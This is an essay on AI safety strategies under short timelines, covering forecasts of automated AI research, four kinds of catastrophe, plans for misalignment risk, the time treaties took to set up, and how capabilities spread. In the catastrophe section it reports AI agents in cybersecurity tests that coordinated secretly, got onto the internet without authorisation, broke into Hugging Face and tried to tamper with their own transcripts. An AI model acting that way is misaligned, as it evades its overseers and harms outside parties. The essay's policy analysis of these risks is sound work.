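# Safety Strategies Under Short AI Timelines and What They Require of International Coordination

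## Short timelines, catastrophic risks and forms of coordination

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, mainly by automating most intellectual work, including AI research. People with "short timelines" think it will probably arrive within about one to five years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues ask governments to take seriously the full automation of AI research within a few years, though they don't say that transformative AI is likely to arrive that soon. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

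Short timelines limit which AI safety measures can help. Every measure has a set-up time, the interval between the decision to adopt it and the day it works, and a measure that needs six years won't help against a system that arrives in two. Many measures also depend on cooperation between people who distrust one another, such as the heads of rival companies or governments. A strategy's usefulness therefore depends on whether it could be ready in time and whose agreement it needs.

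### How automated research could compress years into months

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute (the computing power for training and running AI) could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The automated researchers would find better training methods, and the improved systems could be put to work on research immediately because new software needs no factory. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years, whereas the population of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor.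 Regulators, diplomats and safety researchers would still work at roughly their usual speed, with months to respond to changes for which they might have expected to have decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, extends the point to science and technology in general, where replacing human researchers with AI could compress decades of development into years or months.

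Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or $r$, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Progress slows if $r$ is below 1, keeps its pace if $r$ is exactly 1, and speeds up for as long as $r$ stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, based on the history of three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If $r$ held at those values after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

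"Nothing else got in the way" is a large assumption. Researchers need compute for experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether experiments must grow this way. A large training run can also take three months or more, even if highly capable systems planned it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expresses this last concern mathematically, using the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite at a finite date, only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote.

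This is a good reason to distrust the most explosive growth curves, but a weaker reason to be calm. A tenfold speed-up does not require growth to approach infinity, and it would already be too fast for most negotiations between states to keep up.

### What the forecasts date

Forecasters who seem to disagree about "when AI arrives" are often dating different events. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, works with these milestones:

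- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This comes closest to transformative AI.
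- **Superintelligence:** AI is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and admitted "huge weaknesses" in their main method. They had been extrapolating the length of coding task that AI can complete without knowing what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

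A much larger revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's own median had previously been about 2030. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

The main cause was a report published five days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and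 guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. The AI Futures Project translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is consistent with METR's estimates, since four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model.

The group's own alternative forecasts show how sensitive the new date is to method. Extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report puts a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation puts it in late 2027. When the forecasters keep only the runs of their full model that reproduce the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median falls to February 2027, but it moves later again when they also require the runs to match a slower pace in May 2026. These results agree more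 closely than independent forecasts would, because they rely on data from the same company and much the same year.

METR's conclusion warrants caution for other reasons too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts it, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The acceleration is clearer when METR adds unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would give competitors a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder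 to check. The report's most striking number, a twelvefold rise in personal productivity, rests on interviews and informal polls of employees, and human researchers still run the process.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual transition, has shifted his view further. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November, Mowshowitz reports, Christiano was speaking of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, which is a different event from the arrival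 of any particular capability.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028, a narrower achievement than replacing every researcher. These dates don't establish a single year to plan for, so a sensible plan has to do some good if the critical events come in 2027 and remain workable if they don't. Mowshowitz also insists on the second condition.

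### Four kinds of catastrophe

Safety strategies address at least four dangers, and the people who propose them do not always have the same one in mind.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. Chan and colleagues illustrate the early stages with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had roughly 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. More capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure. As AI takes over the research, people may also lose the expertise to notice that something has gone wrong.

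*Misuse* means that people cause catastrophic harm with AI, deliberately or through carelessness. Biological weapons are the standard example because attack is so much faster than defence. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and inject each person individually.

*War between states* could follow from the mere expectation of an intelligence explosion. A government that believes a rival's modest lead will soon become a decisive military advantage has a reason to threaten or strike first. (A lead, in this context, is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, in months to reach the same capability.)

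*Seizure of power by a few people* does not require AI to malfunction. A ruler who wants to break the law today depends on many officials and soldiers, who may refuse. Automating their work removes part of that check. The people who seize power could be in a government or in a company with secret access to the best systems, and their rule might be very hard to end.

A strategy can reduce one of these dangers and increase another. Confining the most capable AI to a single guarded project keeps it away from terrorists but alarms rival states and puts a great deal of power in a few hands. The most systematic treatment of these trade-offs is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It distinguishes four scenarios. In *Off Switch and Halt*, states build the means to stop dangerous AI development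 everywhere, and eventually use them. In the *US National Project*, the American government races ahead to gain control over AI worldwide. In *Light-Touch*, private development continues with little government intervention. In *Threat of Sabotage*, states hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far. Barnett and Scher rate the scenarios as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
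|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" covers lasting harmful arrangements such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, which makes it somewhat broader than a seizure of power. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who think building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction, and who favour the scenario that scores best. Someone who expects AI to be easier to control would give the National Project a better rating in the first column, but that alone would not improve its ratings in the third and fourth. Even the Halt gets only a middling score for lock-in. Chan and colleagues note that a government could misuse a power to slow AI by applying it to every company except its favourite.

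### Four forms of coordination

"International coordination" can mean anything from a habit to a bureaucracy, and the differences matter when time is short.

A *shared norm* is an expectation about conduct that people follow without a binding commitment. Some leading AI companies voluntarily track how much of their research AI now does, and Chan and colleagues would like to see norms for reporting such early-warning signs between countries. Coverage of these signs is still patchy. Norms are easy to start and abandon because they need no signatures.

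In an *alliance*, states pool their strength, usually to counter outsiders. NATO's members, for example, have been committed since 1949 to treating an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Members of an AI alliance might share chips, security or access to models. The alliance would not need the consent of the rival it is meant to outpace, but its terms would not bind that rival, which is not a party to the agreement.

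An *agreement between states* sets out what each party will do or refrain from doing, and the parties may well be adversaries. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy a whole class of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. Because adversaries do not trust each other's promises, such agreements usually depend on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is complying.

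A *standing institution* has staff, a budget and a mandate that outlast any single crisis. Writers on AI most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites around the world. An institution can apply rules to cases that the drafters of a treaty didn't foresee, but it has to be set up before anyone can use it.

These forms of coordination can be combined. NATO rests on a treaty, as does much of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection work. But a strategy that needs only a norm among a handful of companies requires far less coordination than one that needs a treaty and an inspectorate.

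### Greenblatt's plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks five plans by how much political will they require and how much time they gain for safety work. The right-hand column of the table adds the MIRI scenario closest to each plan.

| Plan | Who must agree | Time gained | Nearest MIRI scenario |
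|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major states, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Off Switch and Halt |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | US National Project |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Light-Touch |
| D | A small team inside a company, with minimal institutional support | No fixed period; limited compute | Light-Touch |
| E | Nobody; there is almost no dedicated effort | None | Light-Touch |

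Under plan C, the leading company uses its lead for safety work and then quickly hands that work over to AI systems, though Greenblatt concedes the handover may be "janky". Under plan D, the small team tries to extract useful safety research from the AI and to prepare a handover that is at least plausibly safe. Under plan E, the task is to create more political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E. The overall risk is the sum of the takeover risk $q_i$ in each situation multiplied by the probability $p_i$ of that situation: $R = \sum_i p_i q_i$. Every ten percentage points of probability on plan E therefore add 7.5 points to the total, while ten points on plan A add only 0.7. Shifting one point of probability from E to A lowers the total by about 0.7 of a point, so even an unlikely treaty can be worth some effort.

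But the most dangerous situation does not necessarily contribute most to the overall risk, since a milder one may be far more probable. Weighing the probabilities against the risks, Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter more than diplomats. MIRI's researchers instead put their effort into the international Halt. They disagree partly about what is achievable. Greenblatt asks what work will be useful given the political will that is likely to exist, while Barnett and Scher want the means to carry out a Halt in place in case there is enough political will for one. The AI Futures Project tried to combine the two approaches in November, when it called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

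The classifications do not match exactly. Greenblatt's plan B buys a few years for safety work, whereas MIRI's National Project aims at American control over AI worldwide. Threat of Sabotage has no counterpart among the five plans. Greenblatt's percentages also cover only takeover by misaligned AI, so a low figure for plan A does not indicate who would hold power under it. The percentages date from October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below what METR later estimated for Anthropic.

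## How long safety measures take to put in place

Greenblatt sorts plans by how much time they would gain for safety work, but setting up a plan also takes time. Every plan therefore has to take less time to set up than there is left.

### The chance of being ready

Call the time until the dangerous AI arrives $T$ and the measure's set-up time $L$, both counted in years from the decision to adopt the measure. The chance that the measure is ready is the chance that $T$ turns out to be longer than $L$:

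$P(\text{ready}) = P(T > L)$

Putting numbers into this requires a forecast of $T$. The simplest forecast assumes that, for as long as the AI has not arrived, the chance of its arriving in the coming year stays the same. Let $q$ be the chance of getting through any one year without it. The chance of getting through $L$ years is then $q^L$. If $m$ is the median, the time by which arrival is as likely as not, then $q^m = 1/2$. It follows that $q = 2^{-1/m}$ and

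$P(\text{ready}) = 2^{-L/m}$

Every additional $m$ years of set-up time halves the chance of being ready.

| Set-up time $L$ | Median $m$ = 2 years | Median $m$ = 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Someone who expects transformative AI in about 20 years can mostly choose between these measures on their merits, since even the slowest has a 0.87 probability of being ready in time. If the median is instead two years, the four-year measure would have to do more than three times as much good as the six-month one to be worth the same, and each month of delay removes about 3% of a measure's remaining chance of being ready in time.

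The curve is only an illustration, and hardly anyone's forecast has this shape. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord describes the forecast that Kokotajlo was giving early that year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of no arrival within 25. A constant yearly chance with the same median would put those two figures at 16% and about 1%. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, then, a one-year measure is somewhat more likely to be ready than the formula implies, and a 25-year project is roughly eight times as likely, though still a long shot. (The AI Futures Project's dates have moved closer since then.)

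To use a real forecast, we also have to decide which event $T$ refers to. Defences against AI-assisted bioweapons have to work by the time a model can give an attacker serious help, which may be well before AI can run a research laboratory. Some measures change $T$. If a pause on large training runs takes effect in time, it pushes back the deadline for every slower measure.

Set-up time is also uncertain, and using its average can understate the chance of being ready. Suppose a measure takes one year if governments are alarmed and seven if they aren't, with even odds. If the median for $T$ is two years, the chance of being ready is 0.71 in the fast case and 0.09 in the slow one, which averages to 0.40. Using the average set-up time of four years would give only 0.25. Nearly all of the 0.40 comes from the fast case, which is a reason to work on keeping the fast route open, even if it may never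 be used.

### How long earlier measures took

Seven earlier measures suggest realistic values for $L$. The last column gives the formula's result for the whole period from first proposal to first operation, using a median of two years.

| Measure | First proposal | Signature | Start of operation | Total | Chance of being ready ($m$ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 1958 | June 1963 | August 1963 | About 5 years | 0.18 |
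| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.5 years | 0.04 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3.6 years | 0.28 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 years | 0.02 |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5.7 years | 0.14 |
| Reciprocal nuclear cuts | September 1991 | None | September 1991 | Days | 0.99 |
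| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 3.8 years | 0.27 |

The date of a "first proposal" is partly a matter of judgement, and for the hotline the choice greatly affects how long the measure appears to have taken. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954, according to the official narrative accompanying the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963). Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) says that a direct link had been suggested without success by 1958. By early 1962, American and Soviet drafts of a general disarmament treaty both provided for rapid communication between heads of state, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

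During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to get through. The United States submitted a working paper proposing a hotline on 12 December, the Soviet Union accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed on 20 June, and the teletype link was operating on 30 August. The hotline took less than nine months from the working paper, and a measure that quick has a 0.78 chance of being ready rather than 0.18. Almost everything favoured it, since only two parties had to agree, drafts already existed, the crisis had recently frightened both sides, and there was nothing to inspect.

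Even so, new hardware can take years to put in place, as Miller's account of the later hotline upgrades shows. Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1971 to add satellite communications, but the satellite link did not begin operating until January 1978. The upgrade took more than six years even though the political argument for a hotline had long been settled. A safety measure that needs new equipment, such as specialised chips for verification, could be slow for a similar reason.

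The Cuban crisis also helped bring about the test ban, but only after years of argument about inspection. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, says that support for a ban grew in 1954, when fallout from an American test reached a Japanese fishing boat and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to testing. Negotiations began in May 1955 and lasted eight years. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes their length to technical problems of verification and deep differences over arms control, made worse by swings in East–West relations. The Americans and British wanted inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow vehemently opposed. An agreement seemed close in 1960, but the downing of an American spy plane over the Soviet Union ended the talks, according to the History Channel's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*.

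The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and the negotiators agreed the terms in only ten days, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. They could do this largely because they narrowed their aim by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, so they did not need inspectors. Testing continued underground. The UN General Assembly adopted a comprehensive ban in September 1996, but by August 2026 it had still not entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires had not ratified it, according to EBSCO.

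In autumn 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union announced nuclear cuts without negotiating them or arranging inspections. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. American bombers came off alert within a day, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced cuts of his own on 5 October. Both leaders could act quickly because there was no treaty for a legislature to ratify. The withdrawals still took months, however, and neither side had a right to check the other's. American officials later questioned whether Russia had kept all its promises. This lack of assurance would matter more for an AI agreement if a party could gain a decisive advantage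 by cheating for a few months.

The IAEA opened in 1957 without a crisis to prompt it, helped by President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology, which gave other states a reason to join. Inspections, the work for which AI writers cite the agency, took longer to set up, and it adopted its first system of inspection rules in 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which greatly expanded that work, was slower still. Ireland first raised the idea in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union then argued for years about whether NATO allies could share control of nuclear weapons, while states without such weapons objected to giving them up and admitting inspectors. After the treaty was signed, ratification by the necessary 43 states took another 20 months.

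The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took less time than the nuclear treaties, even with many parties. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed controls in 1983, and a general convention on the ozone layer followed in March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. With the convention already providing a forum, negotiators produced the protocol in nine months, between December 1986 and September 1987. They also dealt with an industry in which a few companies made most of the chemicals, and they relied on states to report their own production and trade instead of sending inspectors.

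The European Commission, 27 governments and the European Parliament all shaped the EU AI Act, and no crisis pushed them to act quickly. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission's proposal, and legislators had to write rules for general-purpose models, which the original text had barely considered. The Act's first prohibitions applied from February 2025, with the duties for high-risk systems following later. Under short timelines, a legislative process this long may produce rules that apply to a technology quite different from the one its drafters knew.

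Seven famous cases are not enough to separate the effect of a crisis from that of a small number of parties or a ready draft. All seven measures also came into operation, so the sample leaves out failures such as the Baruch Plan, the United States' 1946 proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. If $s$ is the chance that a measure ever comes into operation, the chance of having it in time is $s \times 2^{-L/m}$, so the table's last column is too optimistic for any proposal that may fail.

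Putting a measure in place does not guarantee that it will succeed either. Miller writes that American and Soviet leaders exchanged twenty messages over the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. They used it to arrange a ceasefire, but at one point they also used it to make threats that intensified the crisis.

### What can be prepared before a crisis

Some of the work in $L$ can be done without political will, by people who have the time. For example, a measure might take two years to set up, including 18 months of drafting and technical studies, and governments might become willing to adopt it two years from now. If nobody has prepared, the measure starts working after four years, and with a two-year median the chance of being ready is 0.25. If researchers have already done the drafting and studies, it starts working after two and a half years, and the chance rises to 0.42.

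The most obvious preparations are drafting treaty texts and model laws. Researchers can also work out what inspectors would need to see at a data centre, and governments can recruit technical staff and choose the officials who would take a call from a rival power. Verification needs an especially early start. In a July interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord recalled that the superpowers proved they had destroyed bombers by cutting them up and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from above. Ord argued that people come up with such ideas after thinking about a problem for a long time, whereas many who call AI verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day.

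Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to domestic policy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and revised by researchers. Expanding unemployment insurance and retraining can take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will be too late. The report recommends contingency plans with explicit triggers for reassessment, for example when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks or when AI does more than half of AI research. But it advises against making the response automatic. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them.

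A ready draft can also be a bad one. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because officials had already wanted many of the powers in it. The government later relied on one section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court found that Congress had never authorised this. Sunset clauses had set some of the surveillance powers to expire, but Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006, so such clauses give only limited protection against a rushed law.

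Sarma and colleagues list other ways AI rules could go wrong. They could impose compliance costs that large companies can bear and start-ups can't, hinder open-source development, and prevent people from using AI for defence. These are reasons to prepare the rules more carefully and to involve critics while there is still time to listen to them. If no draft exists, politicians will still act after a disaster, but with fewer options.

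An incident frightening enough to unite governments may come late, because it is more likely when AI is already very capable. That could leave only a few months to respond. Plans that depend on a warning therefore need a final stage that can be completed very quickly, and some measures have to be in place before any warning comes.

### Planning for short or broad timelines

If preparation takes effort, people must decide which future to prepare for. A comment beneath Ord's essay makes the case for concentrating on short timelines. The commenter puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argues that work aimed at those years has more effect because the risk is higher and fewer people are otherwise prepared for it. The commenter also argues that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. If AI takes longer,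 most of this work should remain useful, whereas work designed for the 2040s tends to be less useful if AI arrives sooner.

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), Jack Clark wrote that he expected powerful AI soon but worried about policies that make sense only if it does come soon. His "no regret" measures include independent testing of AI, better government monitoring of the economy, and stronger security at AI companies, all of which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. He contrasted them with mandatory testing before release, security strict enough to make a company's staff miserable, and dramatic public demonstrations of misuse. If the danger did not appear when expected, such steps could provoke a backlash and make officials less willing to listen the next time. Yet Clark also thought the no-regret measures would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful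 systems arrived in 2026 or 2027.

Ord proposes hedging across a broad distribution of timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation uses the readiness formula but replaces the constant yearly chance with Ord's forecast. A 20% loss is smaller than the usual difference between someone's best project and their second best, and Ord guesses that a project needing five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time.

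Governments still shouldn't assume that advanced AI will arrive on the most convenient date. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who carries on as normal after hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may be doing too little to prepare for late arrival. Another commenter disagrees about the specialists, saying that research on problems other than alignment almost never considers how to solve them under short timelines.

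International coordination would involve different leaders depending on when transformative AI arrives. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A plan built around the present leaders suits only the first of those periods. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord gives the example of a European alternative to the leading American AI projects, which would be pointless with two years left but might be the most important thing to build with ten.

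The most detailed comparison of the two approaches is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which separates the probability of a scenario from its "leverage", the good that someone's work would do if the scenario came about. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For work against AI takeover, leverage depends on how far the work reduces the risk, $\Delta$, and on how good the future would be if humanity avoided takeover, $V$. Including the probability $p$ of each scenario, the case for concentrating on 2027 rather than 2035 is

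$p_{2027}\,\Delta_{2027}\,V_{2027} > p_{2035}\,\Delta_{2035}\,V_{2035}$

Two contributors separately estimated $V$ by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as extreme concentration of power. One found the 2035 future 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 one, and the other found it 1.54 times as valuable. If the two dates were equally likely, someone would need to achieve a 29–54% larger risk reduction in the 2027 scenario to justify concentrating on it. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage that. Funders may not, because two years is too short to build organisations that can spend very large sums well. For work on improving the future after humanity has avoided takeover, Forethought tentatively favours the longest timelines.

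The value estimates are the weakest part of the argument because they rely heavily on political judgements, especially that China would have more influence if AI came later and that this would make the future worse. Forethought says that the same people might have reached the opposite ranking on a different day. The probabilities matter at least as much. If automation by 2027 is twice as likely as the 2035 scenario, work on the earlier scenario is equally worthwhile if it reduces risk by 0.65 to 0.77 times as much as work on the later one. Forethought published its note in January 2026 and Ord his essay in March 2026, months before METR's report of November 2026 on the acceleration at Anthropic. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's revised forecast for 2027 has a stronger case for short-timeline work than these essays suggest, at least for people who can begin at once.

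Measures that are useful on any timeline avoid part of the dispute. Sarma and colleagues recommend government expertise in testing AI, systems for tracking its capabilities and forums for international coordination, all of which would still be useful if AI took an unexpected technical direction. Google DeepMind applies a similar idea to its own research in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Because short timelines are plausible, the company wants an "anytime" approach made up of safeguards that developers can build into current systems. The paper leaves out more foundational research.

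Choosing only measures that are useful on any timeline can rule out the strongest ones. A legal power to halt dangerous training, for example, might be essential in 2027 but damaging if a government used it too early. Legislators could reduce that risk by passing the law in advance and requiring specific evidence before anyone may use the power. If the government respected that requirement, the main costs of a false alarm would be drafting the law and maintaining the staff to carry it out.

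## How fast capabilities spread from the leaders to others

A safety measure that is ready in time also has to keep working. Rules for a few leading AI developers are enough only while nobody else can build a dangerous system, and others usually can eventually. The faster they catch up, the sooner any restriction on the leaders stops being useful.

### Seven channels

Other developers may discover a method for themselves. Secrecy slows them down, but employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Published research spreads methods faster, but leading companies have become less willing to publish it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) contrasts OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its report on GPT-4 in 2023, which revealed almost nothing about the model's design, data or algorithms. Companies still publish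 some research that would help others catch up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the example of distributed training, in which separate clusters of chips train one model together.

A developer can also spread the capability by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Recipients avoid nearly all the cost. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Stealing the weights has the same effect, and the thief has little data to copy, since the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte.

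In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs the stronger model's outputs but not its weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities but took only 3% as much computing to train.

The last two channels make it cheaper to train a model from scratch. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more computing, and algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed for a given capability. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

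Companies, states and international agreements can slow different channels.

| Channel | A company could | A state could | An agreement could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Do very little | Limit rivals' access to chips | Restrict research on general AI capabilities |
| Published research | Keep its methods secret | Restrict publication at home | Apply the same limits to all parties |
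| Open-weight release | Keep its weights private | Ban dangerous releases at home | Ban them in every member state |
| Distillation | Monitor and limit customers' access | Penalise firms that do it | Commit other states to stopping it |
| Theft of weights | Strengthen its security | Help companies resist foreign spies | Forbid theft, though checking is hard |
| Cheaper hardware | Do very little | Control exports of chips and chip-making equipment | Track chips from the factory onwards |
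| Algorithmic progress | Withhold its own advances | Restrict some research at home | Restrict it everywhere |

Of the ways capabilities spread, companies have the most control over open-weight release, but only before it happens, because nobody can retrieve the copies afterwards. Governments have not always focused on this channel. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models apparently doesn't cover open models so far.

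Creating a model is irreversible even if the model is kept secret. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett points out that a developer who wanted to hide a copy would have an easier job than an outside thief. Even a government that sincerely ordered a model deleted could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

Hardware is easier to control as long as a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than finding those already sold. Restrictions on research would be harder to enforce, although the people who can advance the most capable systems are still fairly few. Inspectors could interview them regularly and notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not open their classified laboratories. If AI systems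 can do the research, interviewing human researchers will accomplish much less.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published the most widely applicable estimate on 29 May 2026. The estimate uses a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap between the two dates was four months, compared with three months in Epoch's earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025.

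The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. They also found an average gap of eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models were released more than eight months apart, so the same set of scores can give quite different impressions of how far behind the followers are.

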